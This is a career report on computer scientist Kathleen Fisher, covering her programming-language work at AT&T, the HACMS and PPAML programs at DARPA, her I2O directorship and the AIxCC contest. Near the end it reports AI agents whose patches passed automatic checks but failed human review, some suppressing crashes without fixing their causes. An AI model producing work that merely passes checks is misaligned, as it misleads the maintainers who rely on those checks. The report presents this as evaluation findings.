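# Kathleen Fisher's career: from programming languages to DARPA and ARIA

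## Designing programming languages: Stanford, AT&amp;T Labs and Tufts

Kathleen Fisher is an American computer scientist and, since February 2026, the chief executive of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. Her field is programming languages: how to design them, and how to prove things about the programs people write in them. She spent about fifteen years in a telephone company's laboratory before she began running research for governments. Her posts, mostly as the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD* lists them, are these:

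- 1996: PhD in computer science, Stanford University
- 1996 to 2011: researcher at AT&T Labs Research, the laboratory of the US telephone company AT&T
- 2011 to 2014: program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense
- to 2021: professor at Tufts University in Massachusetts, and chair of its computer science department from 2016
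- October 2021 to April 2022: deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O)
- from April 2022: director of I2O
- after I2O: head of the cybersecurity initiative at RAND, a US research institute
- since February 2026: chief executive of ARIA

### Cheap proofs and expensive ones

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving, in a form a machine can check, that software has a stated property. The work required depends on the property. Type checking is among the easiest of these methods to use. A type system is a set of rules by which a programming language rejects programs that misuse data, for instance by adding a number to a function, and the checker applies the rules automatically whenever a programmer compiles. The guarantee is correspondingly weak, and a payroll program that passes may still pay everybody twice.

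Full functional correctness is the hardest property to prove. It means that a program does what its specification requires in every case. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. Such a proof would catch the double payment if the specification forbade it. Experts have traditionally spent years on these proofs. Memory safety falls between the easy and hard extremes. It guarantees that a program reads and writes only the memory it should, which rules out a common class of attacks. Java provides this guarantee for ordinary programs, but C doesn't, so somebody has to prove it separately for a C program.

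Fisher's thesis was about type systems, and High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), the program she later founded at DARPA, funded much stronger proofs about vehicle software than type systems provide. While at Tufts, she said in the episode *Dr. Kathleen Fisher* of Building Better Systems, a podcast by the research company Galois, that automatic tools would never finish every proof. When they fail, a person has to take over with an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks the steps its user supplies. She thought the support for people using these provers was about as good as the support for programmers had been when she was an undergraduate. Her own students' finished proofs left her unsatisfied because the scripts are mostly commands to the prover and don't show the argument itself.

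### The Stanford thesis

Fisher wrote her thesis, *Type Systems for Object-Oriented Programming Languages*, under John Mitchell. Object-oriented languages bundle data with the operations on it, called methods, and let programmers build new kinds of object by extending old ones. In the early 1990s large companies were rewriting operating systems in these languages, but the type systems had not kept up. Kim Bruce complained in *A paradigmatic object-oriented programming language* that several of the languages had significant "type-insecurities", meaning that a program could pass the type checker and still misuse its data. Other type systems were so rigid that programmers overrode them by hand, which brought the errors back.

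In a standard example of the difficulty, a drawing program has points, each with a method `equals` that compares its position with another point's. A programmer extends points to coloured points and rewrites `equals` to compare colours too. Because a coloured point seems to be a kind of point, an overly permissive type checker accepts one wherever the program expects a point. Older code may then call `equals` on a coloured point to compare it with a plain one. The new method tries to look up the plain point's colour, which does not exist, and the program fails.

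A sound type system catches this before the program runs. It can let coloured points reuse the code of points, but it must prevent them from being used as points if their `equals` needs another coloured point. The difficulty is rejecting these cases without also rejecting harmless programs. Stanford University's list of Mitchell's publications includes two papers that Fisher and Mitchell wrote together on typed object-oriented languages, one from 1994 and one from 1996, the year of her doctorate.

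### Hancock

Fisher went to AT&T because the job market was terrible and the company offered her a full-time post. She told Building Better Systems that people at the lab wondered why they had a language theorist. She looked for work that AT&T would find useful, and found two statisticians, Corinna Cortes and Daryl Pregibon, who spent their days on a kind of programming they disliked.

Cortes and Pregibon were building what they called signatures, small profiles of individual telephone numbers that a program updated every day from the previous day's calls. *Hancock* (Bonachea, Fisher and colleagues, 1999) describes two uses. The system raised a fraud alert if a customer's calls ran far above the usual level, and a marketing alert if they dropped suddenly, because the customer might have switched to another long-distance company.

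The volume of data made this simple idea hard to carry out. One weekday's call records came to about 6.5 gigabytes, and a typical signature took two hours to compute on one processor of a large machine of the time. The collection of profiles didn't fit in memory, so programs had to keep reading it from disk and writing it back. The statisticians wrote these programs in C and compressed each profile heavily.

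The numbers Fisher recalls differ slightly from those she and her colleagues published at the time. The fuller published account is a 2004 paper she wrote with Cortes, Pregibon, Anne Rogers and Frederick Smith, which Garofalakis, Gehrke and Rastogi reprinted in *Data Stream Management* (2016).

| Account | Calls a day | Customers | Bytes per profile in C | Bytes per profile in Hancock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
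| Bonachea and colleagues | over 250 million | several hundred million numbers | 2 (used as an illustration) | no figure |
| 2004 paper, in Garofalakis and colleagues | about 300 million | about 100 million accounts in a day's calls | 2 to 4 | over 100 |
| Fisher, on Building Better Systems | about 350 million | about 350 million | 2 | 120 |

By the figures she gave in the interview, 350 million profiles take 0.7 gigabytes at 2 bytes each and 42 gigabytes at 120 bytes each, a sixtyfold increase. The published figures support at least a twenty-fivefold increase, so the interview figures are somewhat high but roughly right.

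One early signature sorted the daily length of calls into sixteen buckets. A bucket number needs four bits, so two bytes can hold only four of them. The Cell Tower signature, the running example in the 2004 paper, took 84 bytes per phone before compression. For each mobile phone, it kept the names of the five towers the phone used most, how often it used each, and how often it used any other tower.

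Hancock, which Fisher designed with Rogers and two younger colleagues, Dan Bonachea and Smith, is a domain-specific language: a small programming language for one kind of task and its users. It extends C, which the analysts already knew. A program in it works roughly like this:

1. It throws out irrelevant calls and sorts the rest by the number that made them. All the calls from one number now sit together, and the program can go through the profiles on disk in order instead of jumping about.
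2. It runs through the sorted calls. The analyst writes only what should happen at the first call from a number, at each call, and after the last one. The compiler produces the nested loops around these pieces.
3. After the last call from a number, it fetches the old profile, blends in the new day and stores the result.
4. If the signature also covers incoming calls, it sorts by the number dialled and makes another pass.

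The blending in an example from Fisher's slides *Ad Hoc Data* (2004) is a weighted average:

new profile = 0.8 × old profile + 0.2 × today's count

If a phone number has a profile of 10 international calls a day and 60 calls today, its profile rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. With another 60 calls tomorrow, it rises to 28. One unusual day moves the profile a fifth of the way to that day's count, and a lasting change in calling habits gradually replaces the old average.

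The extra bytes came from the way Hancock stored the profiles. It compressed them in small groups and indexed the groups, so a program looking up one number had to unpack only that number's group. In the Cell Tower example, a group covers 100 telephone numbers. The language also made programmers declare, once, how to convert between the exact value they used in computations and the approximate value they stored to save space. Programmers had confused the two in the old C programs, causing numerous bugs.

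By April 2004, according to Fisher, AT&T had written all its signature programs in Hancock. As an example of the benefit, the 2004 paper reports that when the area codes 866 and 877 became toll-free, the team changed two lines in one file and recompiled. It also reports that the larger profiles made possible fraud applications that analysts had thought infeasible. The comparison of program length is weaker evidence, because Bonachea and colleagues had only one old C program to compare with their own. That program used about 1,500 lines for three signatures, with file handling mixed in, and they conceded that a fair comparison was very hard.

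In the interview, Fisher puts the savings to AT&T at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Neither the 1999 paper nor the reprinted one gives such a sum, and people outside the company probably couldn't check it. Part of the credit belongs to Cortes and Pregibon, who had the idea of signatures and had already shown that the business wanted them. Fisher herself thinks that without Hancock some other solution would probably have turned up, or the analysts would have stopped adding new applications.

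She and Rogers were unusually good at getting people to use a new language. They showed the analysts sample programs before any compiler existed, and one reaction that Fisher quoted in her slides was "Wow, you can talk about the things that matter!" They also kept the basic structure that the analysts' existing code used to store profiles, which outsiders had criticised, because they found that it gave very fast access. Only a handful of researchers ever had to learn Hancock, because everyone else in the company got the results through a web page.

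A tool that profiles every caller can also be used for surveillance. In October 2007, Wired published Singel's *AT&T Invents Programming Language for Mass Surveillance*. The article drew on a 2001 paper by Cortes, Pregibon and Chris Volinsky about "communities of interest", the circles of numbers that call one another, which AT&T had used to find fraudsters through their contacts. According to Princeton CITP's *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, the FBI had asked several telephone companies for the same kind of analysis; Verizon said it had no such technology, and AT&T did not refuse.

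Fisher did not write the 2001 paper, though her slides present calling circles as one of Hancock's applications. A direct link between the language and the FBI is much less certain. Route Fifty's *AT&T language tracks phone usage* (2007) treated the bureau's interest in Hancock as speculation by Wired, and noted that AT&T had first developed the language for marketing. The headline was unfair about Hancock's purpose but reasonable about its capability, because whoever reads it, a file of the five towers each phone uses most shows where people spend their time.

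### PADS

Fisher found that the input was still the painful part of writing signatures. Somebody had to describe the incoming data to the program, and the data never quite matched the description. Her next language, PADS, which she began at AT&T with Robert Gruber, is only for writing such descriptions. The user states what the data should look like, and the compiler generates the tools for handling it.

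Suppose two weather stations send in these lines (the example is invented, and the notation simplified):

```
2024-03-01|Leeds|7
2024-03-01|York|-
2024-03-02|Leeds|870
2024-03-02|York|9
```

A description might read:

```
record Reading {
  Date     day;      '|'
  Text     station;  '|'
  Integer  celsius   where -60 <= celsius <= 60
}
```

The compiler uses this to generate a parser, which turns each line into a record that a program can use. A conventional parser might stop at York's dash, but the PADS parser continues to the end and returns its best reading of every line, along with an error report. Here the report would mark the dash as a non-integer and 870 as an integer outside the permitted range. The compiler also generates a printer, which turns records back into text, and a summary tool, which would show that half the temperatures are faulty and that the good ones are 7 and 9.

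The analyst often wants that summary first. Perhaps she rings York and learns that a dash means the thermometer was switched off. She changes the last field to "an integer or a dash" and runs the tools again. Now only one of the four temperatures is faulty, and it is a real mistake. The description now documents the data accurately, which the official documentation in many companies does not. When Fisher's team ran the summary tool on web server logs, they found that the format specification in the book they were using was wrong.

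Her 2004 slides describe three groups of early users. Statisticians at AT&T had been following customers' orders with fragile scripts, and the PADS versions ran faster. Billing auditors received thousands of files a day in hundreds of formats from old Cobol systems, so the team wrote a translator that turned Cobol descriptions into PADS ones. The third group checked internet traffic for violations of the published protocols. The slides give no measurements, and PADS had not yet been released.

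*From Dirt to Shovels*, a 2008 paper Fisher wrote with David Walker of Princeton and others, presented a way to infer the description from raw data, so that users no longer had to write it themselves. A program analyzes a sample, proposes a structure, and passes the result to the PADS compiler, which generates the usual tools. Fisher told Building Better Systems that the method recovers structure reasonably well but would be hopeless against an adversary who designed the data to defeat it. She added that most data comes from somebody merely "semi clueless". Users can edit the description, and will usually want to, for example to add a name like `celsius` that appears nowhere in the file.

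Fisher also returned to proofs in her work on PADS. She and her colleagues defined such descriptions mathematically and proved that printing a record and parsing it again gives back the same data, as far as possible. The exceptions mostly involve white space, which she called "ridiculously complicated".

### When to build a language

After building two languages that people used, Fisher told Building Better Systems that it is better to make a library unless there is a compelling reason for a new language. A library adds functions to a language programmers already know and works with the tools they already have. Even when there is a compelling reason for a new language, a library may do better because people dislike learning languages.

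She sees four serious reasons to create a language rather than a library. The first is that some tools can analyse programs only if the language leaves out dangerous features, and a library's users can still use the whole host language. The second is type checking that the host language cannot provide. The third is control. The user's program calls a library, whereas Hancock supplied the overall computation and the analyst filled in the pieces. The fourth is the need to produce many tools from one description, as PADS does.

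Hancock passes this test on both control and types. In a C library, the analysts would have had to switch off type checking each time they fetched a profile, and undetected errors were hard to find in data on that scale. But in 2004 Fisher and her coauthors gave more weight to an argument they called sociological, that Hancock gave analysts a vocabulary of their own and let them think about profiles instead of disks. In the later interview, sociological considerations mostly count against new languages. Both views can be right, because Hancock had a few users with a pressing need for something better, while most languages have to win over many people who are comfortable with what they already use.

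### Tufts and the profession

Fisher's research at Tufts covered domain-specific languages, formal methods and program synthesis, in which a tool writes a program from a description of what it should do. She had already worked on synthesis with Peter Hawkins, Alex Aiken, Martin Rinard and Mooly Sagiv, and their paper on generating data structures automatically won a best paper award in 2011. She chaired the computer science department from 2016 to 2021. According to Tufts University's *Kathleen Fisher*, she left to become deputy director of I2O. Outdated profiles on the websites of CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Big Think still list her as chair. While directing I2O, she remained at Tufts as an adjunct professor, according to the Foresight Institute's *Kathleen Fisher*.

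Alongside these jobs, Fisher did a great deal of unpaid work for her field. She chaired SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGPLAN runs the field's leading conferences and gives its awards. Conferences matter more in computer science than in most sciences because researchers publish much of their best work there. The program chair leads the committee that decides which papers get in, and Fisher held that role at three large conferences: ICFP, on functional programming, in 2004; OOPSLA, on object-oriented programming, in 2011; and PLDI, on language design and implementation, in 2019.

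She also co-founded SIGPLAN's Programming Languages Mentoring Workshop, which aims to bring more women and members of underrepresented minorities into the field and which came to run at all four of the group's main conferences. For three years she co-chaired CRA-W, the Computing Research Association's committee on the status of women. She argues for this work partly on grounds of fairness and partly because she believes that talent for computer science is spread evenly across the population, so a field that draws on a narrow part of it must be turning good people away. As one remedy, she recommends that hiring committees set their criteria before they look at any candidates.

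The ACM made her a Fellow in 2010, citing her "contributions to programming language design, theory, and practice" as well as her service to the computing community. SIGPLAN gave her its Distinguished Service Award in 2013, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science elected her a Fellow in 2021.

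## Running a research program: HACMS and PPAML at DARPA

Fisher joined DARPA as a program manager in 2011. Program managers propose a program, choose the teams that do the research, and run it for a limited term, often leaving before the program ends. Fisher started two programs before she left in July 2014: HACMS, on vehicle software, and Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML).

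### The pitch

A DARPA program starts with a talk to the tech council, a meeting of the agency's heads. The program manager has about an hour and a set of slides to explain what she wants to do, why DARPA should do it, what it will cost, how long it will take and how to measure progress. Fisher asked for many millions of dollars. She told Building Better Systems that the council said yes, although some members thought the idea ridiculous because real systems were much too complicated. She conceded that the sceptics had good reason to doubt it. Researchers had been promising verified software for about fifty years, and for most of that time they had managed only toy systems.

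Fisher pointed to two serious pieces of verified software that already existed. One was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. A team at the Australian laboratory NICTA, later called Data61, had proved the full functional correctness of seL4's C code. The other was CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy at the French institute INRIA. Compilers can introduce bugs into correct programs, but Leroy had proved that the assembly code CompCert produces behaves as the C source does.

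Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, give these figures for the two:

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Code | about 10,000 lines of C | 42,000 lines, including the proof |
| Proof | about 480,000 lines | (included above) |
| Work | 2 person-years to build, 11 to prove, 9 more on tools | 3 person-years |
| Speed | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified microkernel | compiled code 12% slower than from the usual compiler, gcc, at its second optimisation level |

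That is 48 lines of proof for each line of seL4. In *The Great Security Update*, a 2025 episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Fisher remembered the proof as smaller, at about 100,000 lines, but this report uses the published figure. CompCert needed less work partly because a compiler, unlike a microkernel, has a short specification (the output must mean the same as the input) and a proof that divides into separate stages, as the compiler does.

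CompCert also shows that a compiler can have bugs even when its proof is correct. John Regehr's group tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in the model of the hardware. The group found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert, but found some in the middle part of every other compiler it tested.

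There was less evidence in 2011 than there would be later. HACMS would depend on seL4 to keep programs apart, but the seL4 team didn't publish its proof that information cannot leak between them until 2013, when HACMS was already under way.

### Vehicles and teams

Fisher limited the problem to remote attacks, because one hacker could use them to strike a whole fleet from another continent. She also let the researchers assume that the hardware worked correctly, but they had to allow for attackers who knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code.

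The program began with two aircraft and two ground vehicles. The aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter, with about 100,000 lines of open-source code, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. The ground vehicles were a robot and a car. Everybody could study the quadcopter and the robot, so researchers tried out their ideas on those first. Specialists with access to the helicopter's and the car's restricted code then applied the ideas that had worked. This let university groups attempt risky research while the industrial teams produced demonstrations.

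Rockwell Collins, Boeing, Galois, NICTA and the University of Minnesota bid together as the air team. The team's work cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. The ground team came from separate bids, and Fisher says it never worked especially well as a team. She was still pleased with the arrangement because she could pick the best individual technologies and see what each one achieved.

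Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) describes one of these, which kept a robot from hitting obstacles. The researchers proved that a controller was safe under a mathematical model of the robot. They then generated a monitor that checks, as the robot drives, whether the robot still behaves as the model predicts and whether the nearest obstacle is further away than the longest stopping distance. If a check fails, the robot goes into a safe mode. The robot also compares its satellite position with the distance its wheels have turned, since a disagreement larger than normal instrument error suggests that somebody is sending false satellite signals.

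The third group was a red team of professional hackers. They came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA program makes progress with aircraft cyber security research* (2016). The red team had six weeks to attack the vehicles before anybody changed them, because the program would have been pointless if the vehicles were already secure.

The hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, the air team's own account by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that they compromised the helicopter within an hour. Boeing's engineers were surprised. Fisher recalls that the hackers took control of all four vehicles, though her 2017 paper makes the weaker claim that all four had "serious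 vulnerabilities".

### How the helicopter was secured

The helicopter had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which talked to the ground station, handled the camera and told the flight computer where to go. The mission software was one large application of 87,000 lines running on Linux, and an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe how Boeing's engineers rebuilt it:

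1. They put the whole system, Linux included, inside a virtual machine running on seL4. This added no security, but it allowed the next step.
2. They split the system into several partitions with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera software on Linux, with whatever bugs it had.
4. They worked out what the new arrangement guaranteed as a whole.

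seL4 separates the partitions by means of capabilities. A capability is a reference to something in the system, such as a block of memory or a message channel, together with the right to use it in a certain way. A program that lacks the capability can't use the thing at all. The camera partition could send image data to the mission software, but it had no access to the encryption keys and no direct line to the flight computer. The seL4 team had proved that no program can gain more authority than the system's access policy allows, whatever code it runs.

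The engineers used Ivory for the rewritten parts. Ivory is a domain-specific language from Galois that produces memory-safe C. It prevents whole classes of C bugs by excluding pointer arithmetic and allowing only fixed-length arrays, limits that a C library could not have imposed.

The helicopter accepted commands from the ground only through an encrypted channel that checked who had sent them. The team also wrote the permitted message formats as a grammar instead of writing the parsing code by hand. The HACMS software discarded any malformed message, which is safer on an aircraft than continuing past bad data, as a PADS parser would have done.

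An architecture model tied these pieces together. It listed the components and every connection between them in a formal language called AADL, and tools checked claims against it. Cofer and colleagues give the example of the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. To support it, the team had to show three things:

- The encryption does its job.
- In the model, every route from the radio to the controls passes through the component that decrypts messages.
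- The running software has no routes that the model lacks. Here the team relied on seL4, and on a tool that generated the system's configuration directly from the model.

Fisher told The Cognitive Revolution that the researchers proved properties of the whole system in this way. They did so for particular properties, but they never had one unbroken proof. Klein and colleagues concede that the link between the seL4 proofs and the high-level security analysis remained informal, and that most of the configuration tool was unverified. The flight computer kept VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system. The team accepted this because only the mission computer had contact with the outside world.

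### The tests

The program had three eighteen-month phases, and near the end of each, the red team got six weeks with the rebuilt vehicles. Fisher points out in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had the source code and had sat in on design meetings. This answers the objection that the team failed only because it didn't know the system.

In the first phase they attacked the quadcopter by radio and could not get in. By then the researchers had proved that its software was memory safe, that it ignored malformed or unauthenticated messages, and that it would eventually act on any valid command that reached it. They had given up some features for this security, and only about 80% of the satellite navigation worked at that point.

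In the second phase, DARPA made the defenders' task harder by giving the red team administrator rights inside the camera partition of both aircraft, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. The red team could run any code it liked there and wrecked the camera software, but it could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight systems. It attacked the quadcopter both on the ground and in flight, but the helicopter only on the ground.

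In the third phase, the red team attacked the helicopter in flight with people aboard. Fisher says the team was trying to crash it. The contractors describe two specific attacks. In one, a virus on a USB device spread from the data-logging software towards the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route and take it into simulated forbidden airspace. The new software stopped both. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, adds that with the old software, the USB virus had disabled the camera and forced the crew to abort the mission.

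Fisher says two test pilots were on board, as does *HACMS*, DARPA's case study. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who didn't touch the controls because the helicopter was flying itself. A safety pilot could override the autonomous system, so the risk was real but smaller than the story suggests. Fisher says the flight was mostly for demonstration, and that everyone in the program already knew the outcome. The six-week assessments are better evidence, because the hackers were free to look for weaknesses nobody had thought of.

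Several years later DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and invited people to break into it, but nobody did. This adds only a little evidence that it was secure, since visitors to a convention have less time and know less about the system than the red team did.

None of these tests covered everything an enemy might try. Radio jamming can stop commands from arriving, and somebody who steals an authorised user's identity can give any order, including one to crash. Fisher thinks the quadcopter is probably still hackable through its hardware. The slides *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* still listed gaps in the seL4 proofs in October 2019. The team had not yet verified how the kernel starts up, had modelled the processor's caches only abstractly, and had not ruled out leaks through the timing of operations. The red team found no memory corruption and no breach of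 isolation in the verified components, but its final report claimed only that the vehicles were resilient against "most forms of attack".

### The date of the flight, and who was in charge

ARIA, in announcing Fisher's appointment, dates the helicopter test to 2014. Fisher places it at the end of the third phase, but says that the program ran from 2011 to 2016. The records from the time give a different timetable:

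- August 2012: the research officially begins
- February 2013: the red team reports on the unmodified vehicles
- January 2014: the rebuilt quadcopter flies in a demonstration
- July 2014: Fisher leaves DARPA
- July 2015: the helicopter flies with seL4 on its mission computer
- February 2017: the helicopter flies under attack
- April 2017: final demonstration

Klein and colleagues give the February 2017 date, which fits the other evidence. Three eighteen-month phases starting in August 2012 would end that month, and in May 2016 Aviation Today still listed the final flight test as upcoming. ARIA's date is wrong by about three years. Fisher was probably preparing the program in 2011.

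So Fisher was no longer in charge when the helicopter flew, or during either attack from inside the camera partition. John Launchbury took over the program from her, followed by Raymond Richards. Fisher can take credit for the idea, getting it past the council, the paired vehicles, the independent red team, and the first phase, which she thinks had already proved the point. Klein and colleagues thank all three managers, and Fisher in particular for "having the vision to start the program". The contractors did the technical work, and seL4 existed before any of them had a HACMS contract.

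### Adoption

Fisher wanted HACMS to change what the Pentagon buys. A procurement officer could demand, for example, a machine-checked proof of memory safety. Contractors would protest that nobody could bid on those terms, and the officer could reply that graduate students had already done it. To win the work, companies would have to train people and improve the tools, and universities would have a reason to teach the subject. Companies that make pacemakers and insulin pumps could then use the same skills.

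Congress took a small step in this direction. Fisher told Building Better Systems that the last two defence authorization acts had named HACMS and directed the Pentagon to explore using it. The clause she quotes elsewhere, from the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, requires the department to study methods "developed under various programs such as the HACMS program", but does not make their use a condition of contracts.

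DARPA itself rated HACMS more favorably. According to Trustworthy Systems, the agency chose it in December 2023 as its "10 Year Game Changer", the program with the most impact when viewed ten years later. In making the award, however, DARPA was judging a program it had funded.

Contractors carried the methods further, mostly with more government research money. Fisher speaks of success on about ten platforms. Besides the original vehicles, these probably include some of the last phase's studies, which covered small robots, ships' control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, but only some reached a working trial. In April 2017 DARPA gave the Rockwell Collins team a contract to apply the tools, at first for US Navy programs. The company, by then part of Collins Aerospace, then joined a successor program, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), and Collins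 Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019) planned demonstrations up to the CH-47, a large transport helicopter. In October 2022, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) still listed as an aim generating systems directly from a verified model, as the HACMS team had done. DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that they have reached parts of government and industry. It doesn't name a purchase in which the buyer required a proof.

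One obstacle is the shortage of experts in formal methods. Fisher and her colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide. Another obstacle is that software companies rarely pay for the damage their bugs cause. Fisher and her colleagues argue that verification might become a good investment if companies did.

Outside defence, the clearest progress by the end of 2025 was at Amazon. Byron Cook, who leads this work there, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company had proved properties of a new hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer. Amazon used Isabelle, the same theorem prover as the seL4 team. ARIA says that HACMS supplied the blueprint for such work at some of the largest technology companies, but Cook says Amazon started by listening to what worried its customers and engineers. HACMS may well have made the approach more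 respectable, but that is hard to measure. In the same conversation, Fisher compared the security of today's software to a house with its doors and windows open. By her own account, the change she hoped for had not reached most software eight years after the helicopter flew.

### PPAML

Fisher's other program was about reasoning under uncertainty. In a probabilistic program, the programmer describes how the data might have arisen, with the probabilities involved, and a general-purpose engine infers the likely causes from the observed data. Suppose a drone's satellite receiver is faulty on 1 flight in 100, and its reported position jumps on 90% of flights with a faulty receiver and 2% of flights with a good one. The programmer enters those three numbers. If the position jumps, the engine computes the chance of a fault as (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 31%. A realistic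 model has thousands of uncertain quantities, and without such an engine an expert has to design and program the calculation for each new model.

PPAML, which DARPA launched in 2013, sought to do for machine learning roughly what Hancock had done for telephone records. People who understood a problem would describe it, and the language would handle the difficult programming. DARPA hoped for shorter programs, richer models and less need for specialists. It funded several languages, including Venture at MIT, Anglican at Oxford and Figaro at the company Charles River Analytics, and helped a small research field grow. PPAML produced nothing as persuasive as the HACMS helicopter. Most of machine learning moved to large neural networks, which learn from examples without a hand-written model of how the data arose. Probabilistic programming remained a tool for specialists, useful mainly where data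 are scarce or the uncertainty itself matters.

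## Directing a research office: I2O and RAND

Fisher returned to DARPA in October 2021 as deputy director of I2O, the office where she had been a program manager. DARPA says she became director in May 2022, while the Hertz Foundation says April. I2O ran most of DARPA's computer science research on AI, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, and it also worked on secure software. In May 2026, after she had left, DARPA revived an old name for the office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (DARPA, 2026).

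An office director works mostly through other people, unlike a program manager. In 2016, when John Launchbury held the job, DARPA described it as setting the office's strategy, hiring its staff, and helping program managers start new programs and get the results into use. Fisher also had to coordinate the work with the rest of the Defense Department and the government.

ARIA puts her portfolio at $500 million, with more than 50 programs and more than 20 program managers. It doesn't say whether that is an annual figure, but it probably is, since the average is at most $10 million a program and the air team's share of HACMS alone cost $18 million. Hiring must have taken much of her time. Program managers typically stay three to five years, so an office with 20 of them has to replace four to seven a year.

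She also had to judge which ideas were worth trying. In *'A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception'*, an interview with the security company Darktrace, she gives the transporter from Star Trek as an example of a bad one. It would be easy to explain why the military wants a transporter, but probably nobody can build one.

All this makes a director's achievements hard to identify. When a program succeeds, the director may have hired the right person, improved the plan, or just not interfered.

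### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented project of her directorship is AIxCC, a two-year contest that DARPA launched in 2023. Teams had to build systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Much of the world's critical infrastructure depends on such software, and volunteers maintain a lot of it.

Fisher explained the motive in December 2023 on The Gradient, a podcast about AI. ExecutiveGov (2023) reports that she wanted to protect American civilian infrastructure from a Chinese cyberattack ahead of an invasion of Taiwan, and that she expected AI to fix "a lot of the low-hanging fruit really really quickly". She also thought researchers would join if DARPA gave them a compelling problem and the best tools. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to help, and in March 2024 the government's health research agency, ARPA-H, joined and added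 to the prize money.

Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024. The top seven each won $2 million (DARPA, 2024) and advanced to the final a year later. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the final and $4 million. The security company Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, won $1.5 million for third. All finalists had to publish their systems' code to receive their prize money. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 a team, for integrating the technology into real infrastructure software.

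*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written with access to the organisers' data, is the fullest account of the final. It isn't neutral, since co-author Taesoo Kim led Team Atlanta, but it describes frankly what went wrong.

The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs, such as Wireshark, which analyses network traffic and has 4.9 million lines of code. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them afresh, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. Each team got $85,000 worth of computing and $50,000 in credits for language models. The systems then ran for about 143 hours while their makers watched. In some tasks a system had to search a whole program, and in others only a recent change to one. It could score in four ways:

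| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

An answer submitted immediately earned full points, and one submitted at the last minute earned half. Repairs were worth the most because they help a program's maintainers most. Each repair had to withstand every triggering input that any team had found. A team that got half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score on that task.

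Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. These numbers come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which the agency corrected after first announcing 70 planted flaws. The corrected version still gives 68% as the share of discovered flaws that the teams repaired; the correct figure is 80%.

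The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 such flaws and 11 repairs, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 repairs.

DARPA gives the average cost as $152 a task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission of any of the four kinds, so it isn't the average cost of fixing a flaw. The same slides put total spending at $359,000. Dividing that by the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that DARPA says the teams repaired gives about $6,600 each. A single system would probably cost less per flaw, because the seven teams often solved the same problems. Even $6,600 isn't much for a serious flaw, since companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars just for reporting one.

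Zhang and colleagues tried an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and the researchers credit language models for most of the difference. Some flaws appear only if the input is, for example, a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form, which random changes almost never produce. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write such a file.

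Reliability mattered at least as much as cleverness. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final, and Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to 219.4 for Trail of Bits, which came second. The researchers think a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

Their most worrying result is that many repairs passed the automatic checks but failed human review. They gave two simple AI agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked for patches. Two people read every patch that passed the checks, and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. One made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges, which no test had covered. The best contest systems did better, with about 84% of Team Atlanta's patches correct, but the figure for another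 finalist, Fuzzing Brain, was 23%.

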